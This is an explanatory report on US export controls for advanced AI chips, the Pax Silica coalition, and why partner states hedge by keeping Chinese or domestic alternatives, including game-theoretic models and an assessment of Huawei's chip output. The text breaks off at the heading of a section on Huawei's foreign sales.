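# Why partners in US-led chip export control coalitions keep ties with China and other alternatives

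## The export controls, the coalition and what hedging means

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and to the equipment for making them. It cannot do this alone, because a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips, Dutch and Japanese companies build machines that no US firm can fully replace, and many new data centres are in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies also do business. Washington therefore asks other governments to restrict their own exports, to guard the US chips they buy, or at least to sign a statement of common purpose. Many cooperate while keeping ties with Chinese customers, suppliers or research partners, or building capacity of their own. Scholars of international relations usually call this hedging.

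### The chips and the machines

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor that does many simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them to train a single model. US rules identify controlled chips mainly by a score called total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a standard unit of computing power, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score near 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, and phone and laptop processors fall far below it.

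US companies, led by Nvidia, design most of these chips, and US companies also write the software used to design them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips. The fast memory beside each processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States is the third supplier. Chip factories buy their machines from a handful of firms: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats that position as a bottleneck for the whole industry. Dutch and Japanese law therefore matters a great deal to US policy, because a ban on selling American etching tools to a Chinese factory is much less effective if a supplier in Tokyo can fill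 the order.

### The US rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its basic tool is the licence. An exporter must apply for one before shipping a listed item, and BIS may approve the application, attach conditions or refuse. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that exporters may not supply with US goods without a licence. BIS added Huawei to the list in May 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in December 2020.

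On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its chip export controls from named companies to all of China. Exporters now needed a licence to send China any chip above set performance thresholds, any computer containing one, or equipment for an advanced chip factory. US citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a factory in any way.

BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule, without which these controls would have missed a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. Export law normally covers goods that leave the country, but this rule also covers some goods that were never in the United States. A foreign seller needs a US licence if the item meets two tests. The first is that the item, or the essential equipment of the plant that made it, is the product of certain US technology or software. The second concerns where the item is going, or to whom. Practically every advanced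 chip factory runs some US machines, so the rule can cover practically every advanced chip. For a third country (any state besides the United States and China whose firms, territory or researchers the controls affect), this means US law can govern a sale between two foreign companies.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 thresholds by making slower chips for the Chinese market that fell just below them. BIS rewrote the thresholds in October 2023. It also extended the licence requirement to about forty other countries, from which chips might be sent on to China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 names to the Entity List. The package also included a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, from which BIS exempted exports from Japan and the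 Netherlands, which by then had their own controls.

The rules a country faces depend on its country group, a category in the US regulations. Group A:5 contains close partners, and A:6 contains a second tier of partners. The D groups contain countries that concern BIS: D:1 for general national security reasons, D:4 over missile technology, and D:5 because of a US arms embargo. A country can belong to several groups at once.

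In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration replaced this patchwork with the AI Diffusion Framework, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers of access. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the tiers. Tier 1 comprised 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, with almost free access. Tier 3, which included China, Russia and other states under arms embargo, had none. Every other country was in tier 2 and could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s in total through 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 did not count towards the cap, and a company that met strict security conditions and cut its supply ties with China could accumulate up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. US companies had to keep at least half of their computing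 power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country.

The cap of 50,000 H100s was fixed in processing performance, so it covered fewer chips as they improved. CSIS converted it to about 22,000 of Nvidia's next generation and 13,000 of the one after. Sorting countries into tiers caused at least as much offence as the cap. Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members, were placed in tier 2 with Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Yemen. Malaysia stood to lose most, since developers there planned to expand data-centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. CSIS expected tier 2 governments to seek tier 1 status and, if that failed, perhaps to assemble a workable set of AI technology that depended less on Washington. This prediction was never tested under the framework, because the Trump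 administration announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

After the rescission, the worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips is still in the regulations, but BIS enforces it only in part, as it described in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a July 2026 rule in the Federal Register. BIS enforces the requirement for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. This covers China, which is in all three D groups, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are in D:4. Israel is also in D:4, but BIS does not enforce the requirement for it as a destination because it is in A:6. The UAE has moved to A:5, though BIS still enforces the requirement there for buyers it has not approved. Malaysia, India and EU members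 face no enforced requirement as destinations, although separate rules on end uses and end users still apply.

A buyer in Malaysia or Poland therefore gets its chips without a licence because BIS has chosen not to apply a rule that it has not repealed. BIS could presumably start applying the rule again with little more than a new guidance notice, so anyone planning a data centre to last ten or fifteen years has little assurance that licence-free access will continue.

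### Three groups that pass for one coalition

Officials and journalists often group three kinds of commitment together as a single US-led coalition on chips, but a government can have made one without the others.

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each introduced their own licence requirements for advanced chipmaking equipment. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore answer to their own governments as well as to the US government, and Dutch and Japanese officials decide which exports to refuse. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, by contrast, make no advanced chips and have little to withhold from China. They receive US chips on conditions set in licences and bilateral deals, and the US government can tighten those conditions or stop the shipments. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals that began in December 2025, places no legal duty on its signatories to restrict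 anything.

Japan restricts sales to China and has signed Pax Silica. The UAE receives chips and has also signed. Saudi Arabia receives chips but has not signed, and neither has Taiwan, whose factories the whole system depends on. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how many states restrict sales to China.

### What Pax Silica asks of its members

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, is about a page long. It mostly expresses beliefs and intentions, using verbs such as recognise, encourage, support and seek. The signatories want to work together on the supply chain from minerals and energy through chips to AI models, reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate on screening investments. They also "endeavor" to give trusted partners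 access to the full range of AI technology. The closest the declaration comes to a promise on export controls is a line calling it important to work together in enforcing "our respective policies" for guarding sensitive technology. The word "respective" leaves each government with the policy it already had.

The Pax Silica declaration does not mention China or require signatories to give up Chinese suppliers or customers. Accounts of the initiative often go further than the document. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) described it as a crucial part of a strategy to push allies to stop working with rivals like China, which may well be what Washington wants. Singapore's digital ministry, in the *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit*, called the declaration non-binding and spoke of investment and opportunity. Accounts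 also differ on what the initiative is about. Much of the Indian press took it for a semiconductor club, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the State Department had always presented it as being more about AI.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the standard complaints about Pax Silica, which are that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind, but found few tangible results after the second summit in June 2026 and warned that partners need to see clear benefits. In November 2026 a smaller group, made up of the United States and nine others, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive technology, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.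 The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Neither the Netherlands nor the European Union signed. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

The roster of the original declaration grew as follows.

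| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| 12–14 January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| 20 February 2026 | India |
| 17 March 2026 | Sweden |
| 16–17 April 2026 | Finland, Philippines |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway |
| 23–26 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
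| 31 July 2026 | Italy |

That makes 27, counting the European Union. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 in August, and the sources disagree on how many parties joined in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), summarising the State Department's list, gave ten. Two entries look doubtful. The Netherlands joined in December 2025 as a non-signing partner, but Focus Taiwan (2026) named it among the new signatories in June. Greece appears in the June group, but Focus Taiwan had already listed it as a signatory in January.

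The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity from the June summit has 35 signers, who, in MLex's summary, commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. It is separate from Pax Silica, which has fewer members, but Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) mistakenly gave 35 as Pax Silica's membership.

Saudi Arabia has not joined the initiative. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads it, said talks on Saudi membership were in their "early stages" (The National, 2026). Gulf News' *Major move* added that Helberg pointed to a substantial AI deal between the US and Saudi Arabia but did not say whether an invitation would follow. Saudi Arabia did not sign in the June or July rounds, or in San Francisco in November.

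Taiwan is more closely involved, though it has not signed the declaration. In a joint statement with the United States on 27 January 2026, it agreed to "endorse the principles" of the declaration, but Focus Taiwan noted that the statement did not specify whether Taiwan would become a signatory. It sent a deputy minister to the June summit, still as a "non-signatory participant". US officials have hinted that it may sign later, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Bean counts Taiwan as part of the grouping, which is reasonable if the grouping includes participants that have not signed.

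The Pax Silica declaration has no exclusivity clause. Singapore and Kazakhstan have joined both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026. But Reuters reported in August that Washington was preparing to tell its partners to pick sides.

### Hedging

The term "hedging" comes from finance, where a hedge is a position that pays out if the main bet goes wrong. In older theories of international relations, a small state facing a rising power would either balance, by arming or allying against it, or bandwagon, by aligning with it. Most Southeast Asian governments did neither, so scholars of the region adopted the term in the 2000s. Evelyn Goh, in *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), described hedging as a set of strategies for a state that cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality, and that cultivates a middle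 position to avoid choosing one side at the plain expense of the other.

*The Essence of Hedging* (2008), Cheng-Chwee Kuik's comparison of Malaysia and Singapore, defines hedging more tightly. A state hedges when stakes and uncertainty are both high and it pursues several policies whose effects are meant to counteract one another. Some policies, such as trade and selective deference, let the state benefit from a good relationship. Others, such as modernising the armed forces or keeping other powers involved in the region, insure against the relationship going bad. The contradiction is deliberate, because the state would have no insurance if all its policies relied on the relationship staying good.

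In *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued that scholars were applying the term "hedging" too broadly. Nearly every country trades with both the United States and China, they wrote, so trading with both reveals nothing about alignment. They reserved the term for behavior that sends ambiguous signals about which great power a state would side with, and that gives the state more autonomy but less of the protection a clear alignment would bring. By this definition, most US treaty allies are not hedging, because their alignment is not in doubt.

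Applied to chips, the strict test would exclude Japan and the Netherlands almost by definition, however many machines their firms sell to China, which seems too narrow. Chip buyers and toolmakers usually insure against refused licences, new tariffs or the loss of a large market, which a treaty does not prevent, and seldom against a war in which they must pick a side. Hedging in this field is better understood as cooperating with one great power while keeping ties or capacity that would limit the damage if that cooperation failed. Lim and Cooper's requirement that hedging involve a sacrifice is still useful as a test of evidence. A government that keeps a Chinese link after Washington has threatened to withhold chips over it is probably doing so on purpose, whereas a link that has never required a sacrifice could have many explanations.

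Hedging differs from non-alignment. A non-aligned state declines on principle to join either power's arrangements, while a hedger joins at least one and keeps alternatives as insurance. The two policies can look alike from outside, and India has elements of both, since it has a long tradition of non-alignment but has signed Pax Silica.

Ordinary commerce is harder to distinguish from hedging. When ASML sells China an older machine that Dutch law permits, profit is enough to explain the sale. The sale is relevant to hedging only if the Dutch government protects such trade partly because it would be valuable if relations with Washington worsened. Governments rarely state such motives in official documents. Better evidence comes from spending that makes little commercial sense, such as a public subsidy for a domestic chip or model that performs worse than the American one on sale, or from a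 government's refusal to close a channel when asked.

Evasion means breaking the rules, for example by shipping controlled chips to China through a shell company with a false end-user statement. Hedging can be lawful, and governments often do it openly. Cases are harder to classify when the law has a gap. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Renting time on chips that stay in Malaysia was not smuggling under the rules in force when CSIS wrote, even though it let a Chinese company use hardware it could not import. Whether Malaysia was hedging depends on why its government allowed this, and cheap land and a large tenant would be enough to explain the decision.

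## Why a state that depends on US chips keeps an alternative

A government that builds its data centres around US chips takes on cut-off risk, the chance that a supplier state withdraws or restricts technology a buyer depends on. It can limit the damage by keeping a fallback, a supply, partner or domestic capacity it could use if it lost its main source. A fallback costs money, usually performs worse than the US product, and may lose the government some goodwill in Washington. Whether it is worth having depends on how much leverage the supplier has and how it treats buyers who keep one.

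### How dependence becomes leverage

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argued that many global networks concentrate power. Scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected these networks to spread power over time, since both sides of an exchange have something to lose. But firms tend to connect to whichever intermediary already has the most connections. For example, each bank that joined SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, made SWIFT more useful to the next one. The intermediary eventually becomes a hub that few users can leave, because a rival network is of little use until many others move to it as well.

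A government with legal authority over a network hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out, if it also has a suitable agency and laws. Farrell and Newman call the first power the panopticon effect and the second the chokepoint effect. The US had both the agency and the laws for banking, so the Treasury could cut foreign banks off. It had no similar means of making US internet companies exclude other countries, so it used the internet for surveillance. The European Union had SWIFT on its own territory but rarely managed to use it, because EU financial regulation was too fragmented. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

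Advanced AI chips fit this description fairly well. Edward Fishman, writing in Foreign Affairs, argues that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly and puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85%. BIS is the agency that administers the controls, and the foreign direct product rule extends its reach to factories in Taiwan. Most buyers have nothing comparable at home. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and almost every other state reaches the best models through cloud services, so the June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models had effects far beyond one company.

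A data centre that loses its chip supplier still has the chips it already bought, whereas a bank that loses SWIFT has trouble the same day. The damage to the data centre grows as those chips age and competitors move to newer ones. But this delay is probably too short to build a replacement, because firms cannot qualify alternative suppliers quickly, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The paper defines digital sovereignty partly as the practical ability to change suppliers, which a state has to pay for before it needs it.

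Farrell and Newman expected states to keep alternatives. Governments that are targets of this kind of pressure, or fear they will be, may leave a network, build another, or look for leverage of their own. When Washington moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, Beijing began a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought that allies could do more damage to US networks than adversaries could, because West European states control important hubs themselves or could credibly build substitutes. They were thinking of finance, but their argument applies at least as well to ASML's position in lithography. In their account, allies put up with US pressure as long as the network's benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks, and a bad enough experience can change that calculation.

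### Why each state's insurance can leave all of them poorer

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this logic formally. The model has one hegemon and a number of identical smaller countries. In the basic version, the hegemon is the United States, which sells financial services. Firms in each smaller country combine the US service with a domestic substitute. The US service works better as more firms worldwide use it, while the substitute works better as more firms in that country use it.

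The game has three stages. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies or limits on its own firms' use of each input, and cannot revise them later. Next, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: make a payment and change what you buy, or lose the US service. Then the firms produce. A firm accepts the offer if

V − T ≥ V°

where V is its profit with the US service, T is the payment, and V° is its profit without the service. The payment can stand for a political concession as well as money. The hegemon raises T until the firm is only just willing to accept, so T = V − V° and the firm ends up with V°.

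Suppose a firm earns 100 with the US service and 60 with the home substitute alone (the numbers are invented). The hegemon can take the difference of 40. If heavy reliance on the US service leaves the substitute underused, and the firm would now earn only 50 with it, the hegemon can take 50. The firm's government foresees this in the first stage. It gains nothing from the extra earnings the US service brings, because the hegemon will take them, and it loses when the firm would earn less with the substitute. In the basic model, its best policy is to ban the US service completely and subsidise the substitute.

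Every other government reasons the same way. Each country is then left with its own small system, and the hegemon has no power because nobody depends on it. Clayton and colleagues prove that all of them would have been better off in a world with no threats and no defences against threats. When one country leaves the US system, the system loses scale and becomes less useful to those who stay, which gives them a reason to leave too. The paper calls this a "fragmentation doom loop". Complete separation is an extreme result of the simple version of the model. In the general version, states only tend to move away from whatever the hegemon controls.

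The hegemon earns more if it commits in advance to taking only a small fixed share of V. If that share is a tenth, the firm keeps 90 and the hegemon gets 10, where before it got nothing. This gives governments a reason to let their firms use the US service. A share close to zero would earn the hegemon very little, and a large one would drive countries out again. On this view, organisations such as the World Trade Organization serve the dominant state partly by making it safer for others to depend on it.

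US chip policy offers buyers little of this kind of commitment. Washington dropped its tiers of access after about four months, and neither the current licence-free arrangement nor the Pax Silica declaration obliges it to keep supplying anyone.

### A small alternative can be enough

The same paper has a more encouraging result for buyers, which is that they may not need much of a fallback. If the hegemon controls a share ω of the foreign supply of some input and withdraws it, the price of the foreign supply as a whole rises by a factor of

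(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one country's version can replace another's. With the value Clayton and colleagues use for financial services, 1.78, a hegemon with 90% of supply can raise the price about 19-fold. With 80% it can manage about 8-fold. Losing a tenth of the market therefore costs the hegemon more than half of that effect. They conclude that an alternative provider with 10% of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure from a US-led coalition, without becoming correspondingly exposed to China.

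This result probably applies less neatly to chips. The estimates use 2019 trade data, and nobody has a reliable value of σ for AI chips. The formula also assumes the buyer is too small to affect prices. One Gulf state that lost its US supply might find enough Chinese chips, but if Washington cut off a dozen states at once, they would all bid for the same limited output. The result helps explain why Washington cares so much about Dutch and Japanese machines, because if a coalition's power drops quickly once its control is less than near-total, one allied supplier staying out would weaken the coalition a lot.

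The model also has only one hegemon, while chip buyers face two. Fishman estimates that China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, which gives Beijing a chokepoint of its own. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* treats the June 2025 "framework deal" between Washington and Beijing as the start of a period in which the United States faces the kind of pressure it has long applied to others. A state that replaces Nvidia with Huawei can therefore still be cut off, by China instead of the United States. To protect itself, it has to keep both suppliers available or build an alternative itself.

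### When the supplier punishes the fallback

A supplier has two reasons to object to a buyer keeping an alternative. In the model above, the hegemon presses foreign firms to use less of their home substitute because it can demand more when that substitute is weak. The supplier may also object because the alternative comes from a rival. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds this second motive by giving the hegemon a direct loss for every unit of the rival's technology that a smaller country uses. Its example is a US attempt to get Huawei equipment out of a small European country.

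Washington can threaten companies or their government. A company deciding whether to drop Huawei considers only the effect on itself, not that its departure makes the equipment less attractive to everyone else, so resistance weakens as each company gives in. A government considers the whole economy and is harder to wear down this way. But when Washington threatens a government, it can link unrelated industries, using the possible loss of US chips in one sector to obtain a ban on Huawei in another. Pressing the government becomes the better choice as Washington's dislike of the rival technology grows. This may partly explain why Washington has gone to the Dutch government about ASML as well as to the company itself.

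How a buyer should respond to a penalty is easier to see in a smaller model. The one below is an illustration with invented numbers, fitted to no country. A state chooses a hedge h between 0 and 1, where h is the fraction of the loss from a cut-off that its fallback would prevent. It wants to minimise

pL(1 − h) + kh²/2 + sh

The first term is the expected loss from a cut-off, with p the cut-off risk and L the size of the loss. The second is the cost of the fallback, which rises faster as the state tries to cover more. The third is the penalty it expects from the United States for hedging, at a rate s. Setting the derivative to zero gives

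h = (pL − s)/k

and if the result is negative the state does not hedge at all. The table uses L = 100 and k = 50.

| Situation | p | s | Chosen h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, mild penalty | 0.10 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Heavier penalty, same risk | 0.10 | 12 | 0 |
| Heavier penalty that also raises the risk | 0.30 | 12 | 0.36 |
| Mild penalty, with an assurance that halves the risk | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 |

Tripling the penalty stops the hedging if the state thinks its supply is as safe as before. If the same threat makes the state see Washington as an unreliable supplier and raises p to 0.3, the state hedges three times as much as it did at the start. In general, a heavier penalty reduces hedging only if s rises by more than L times the increase in p. Here s rose by 8, so the threat increases hedging if it adds more than 8 percentage points to the perceived risk. At p = 0.3, the state's total expected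 cost also rises, from 9.6 to 26.8. An assurance that halves the perceived risk reduces hedging nearly as much as the heavier penalty does when p is unchanged, and it lowers the state's expected cost.

The model treats the cut-off risk p as independent of the hedge h, so it leaves out the threat Washington would most like to make, which is that a state must drop its Chinese tie or lose the chips. Suppose instead that p is 0.10 for a state with no hedge and rises by 0.05 times h as it hedges. With s back at 4, the chosen hedge falls from 0.12 to 0.025. So a threat discourages hedging if it depends on the buyer's conduct, but encourages hedging if it makes supply look unsafe whatever the buyer does. Real threats usually mix the two, and the buyer has to guess the proportions.

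Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, reach a similar answer from a planner's point of view. In their model, a government opens up to foreign technology until further openness would add as much risk as benefit. For Saudi Arabia and the UAE, they recommend partial openness with safeguards. The supplier in their model does not react to the buyer, so the model cannot show a threat backfiring. They also make the useful point that control over AI models depends on both data and computing power, and that money spent on one achieves little without the other. In the terms used here, k may be very high for a state that starts with neither.

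### Swing states, and the Korean test

Some buyers have more bargaining power than the models above assume. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) describes "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical capacity and enough flexibility to avoid an exclusive alignment. They cannot impose rules on others, but both great powers lose something by alienating them. Tran illustrates three strategies with one country each. South Korea delays commitments and hedges. Singapore practises selective alignment, cooperating with different powers on different tasks. India mediates, for instance by using its 2023 G20 presidency to bring development goals into AI talks.

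In this theory, delay is valuable because a country that rebuilds its supply chains and technical standards around one power cannot easily undo the change. Waiting lets a government see which rules last before it commits. Since nobody can fully inspect how an advanced AI model works, governments also have to rely on audits and certificates, and Tran argues that trusted middle powers gain influence by providing them.

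South Korea is a good test because it is a US treaty ally, yet by Tran's figures more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. It is the second-largest producer of semiconductors, with over 60% of the memory segment. After the 2022 controls, it obtained US waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, which gave the companies time to plan. Tran interprets this as South Korea turning delay into bargaining power.

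The waivers are the best evidence for the theory, and they suggest that Washington was reluctant to hurt a supplier it needed. But they lasted only as long as US officials allowed, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them, so whatever power Seoul had gained was not very secure. Tran presents Korea's tier 1 status under the AI Diffusion Framework as part of Seoul's response to those signals, but the framework came before them, and Washington had already announced its rescission by then. The Korean AI law that Tran also cites dates from January 2025, which is also before the signals. This leaves a 100-trillion-won growth fund, which supports Korean AI models among other things, as the main candidate for a hedge made in response.

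Even the Korean models may not stem only from fear of a cut-off. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, trace part of the push for them to GPT-4's statement that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which contradicted Seoul's position. A government with that complaint would want its own model even without that fear. If the model needed US chips to run, it also wouldn't protect the country against losing them.

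South Korea does not look very hesitant about alignment either. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on the first day and the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. It seems to have committed politically while bargaining for commercial exceptions, which is a narrower form of hedging than Tran describes. The argument about opacity adds little here, since Korea's leverage comes from memory chips and factories, not from the difficulty of interpreting neural networks. Tran does not claim a full causal theory and says the mechanisms may work without deliberate intent. That qualification is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a country that delays for any reason will look like a swing state.

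### Reasons that have nothing to do with insurance

Governments also keep Chinese ties because companies want them. An exporter with a large Chinese market will lobby for exceptions, and a ministry may grant them without considering the risk of a cut-off. Lobbying can also work against keeping an alternative. Farrell and Newman note that a state's ability to resist pressure depends partly on its independence from businesses that profit from the existing network. Some of the keenest promoters of sovereign AI are US suppliers. Yew and colleagues describe companies selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments, and reproduce a map of Nvidia's sovereign AI projects from a 2024 investor presentation. A data centre full of Nvidia chips may be useful to the country that buys it, but that country still depends on US chips.

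Status is another motive. Yew and colleagues argue that governments use AI partnerships to win recognition as serious technological powers, and they see Canada's domestic computing infrastructure programme partly as a bid for that recognition. Unlike a hedge, a project built for prestige does not have to work in an emergency, though both produce national models and data centres.

Rulers may also keep an alternative to help themselves stay in power. Jiang and Belli, cited by Yew and colleagues, argue that governments often use the language of digital sovereignty to disguise tighter control over their own populations. A government that wants surveillance tools with little scrutiny might prefer a Chinese or domestic supplier even if it trusted Washington completely. The hedge model has no term for this motive, so its effect would be misread as a high p or a low s.

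Some states also keep an alternative because they are slow to act, which US officials could easily mistake for a strategy. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) observes that many decision-makers see no obvious reason yet to choose between US and Chinese technology. Some have probably not considered the question in detail. A country may lack an agency with the power to close a data centre's Chinese accounts, or may not know who rents the machines.

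### What to look for in the country cases

These explanations lead to different expectations, and the record of particular countries can help separate them.

1. Spending on fallbacks should start or grow soon after a scare, such as a refused licence or a sudden change in US rules. A programme that was already under way before any scare needs another explanation, probably status or ordinary industrial policy.

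2. Governments should give up a Chinese tie when Washington names it and then supplies the chips dependably. They should add to their fallbacks when Washington tightens rules for everyone or reopens a settled deal. If broad threats reduce hedging as reliably as specific ones, perceived cut-off risk matters less than the model implies.

3. States should hedge first where it is cheap. Chatham House points out that India and Brazil have built their own digital identity and payment systems at a fraction of what advanced economies spent, while Europe is likely to remain dependent on others for semiconductors. Software and AI models should therefore come well before chips.

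4. Countries that make something Washington cannot easily replace should pay smaller penalties and keep more business with China. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea should have more room than the Gulf states. If Gulf states keep comparable ties at no greater cost, bargaining power of this kind explains little.

5. A fallback that a state holds as insurance should still work without US permission. If most "sovereign" projects would stop growing as soon as US chip deliveries stopped, then prestige and salesmanship are better explanations for them.

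6. A tie that survives through neglect should end fairly soon after a US official asks about it. If the government considers the request, refuses, and accepts a cost for refusing, it is probably hedging. If the exception it defends happens to match the product range of one large exporter, lobbying is the more likely reason.

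## What the alternatives can supply

A state that lost its supply of US chips or models could buy chips from Huawei, download a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run without the maker's continuing permission), or use its own data centres and models. How much each option would help depends on its supply, performance and price, and on whether another government could block it too.

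### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output for the year would be about 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The top of Epoch AI's confidence interval is 6%.

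A single small country could still get many chips from Huawei's annual output of 880,000. The AI Diffusion Framework's cap of about 50,000 H100s for a tier 2 country is less than 6% of that output. But a dozen such countries would need about two-thirds of it, and Huawei already cannot meet demand in China. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that limited production capacity was holding Huawei back, and that it had raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, the version of its current chip with the faster memory, by 60%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is at least half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

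The main bottleneck for Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, which US controls keep it from buying freely. Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use a slower kind of memory instead. Another 430,000 or so will be the older Ascend 910C, with Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the ban or obtained through smuggling. When analysts took a 910C apart, they found a processor made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and if Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A buyer who chooses Huawei to avoid US export controls would therefore depend on a company whose output those controls still limit.

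Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts, and three of them appeared to be running. They then inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's past sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation. They estimated that the campus held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s.

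This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Satellite images don't show the chips, so the estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950 at about half an Nvidia H100. By the same measure it is weaker than the 910C, which Cottier and Bye put at 0.76 of an H100. Huawei shrank the processor for the 950, probably because it now relies more on SMIC, whose less mature process would leave too many large processors defective. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. But Huawei's software is less mature, so customers probably get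 less out of the hardware than the ratings suggest. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones more for running the finished model, according to The Straits Times. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too.

Huawei's price advantage is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, while the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model is answering users. If the $20,000 figure predates the 60% price rise, the 950DT now costs $32,000 and is worse value on both measures.

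### What Huawei has sold abroad

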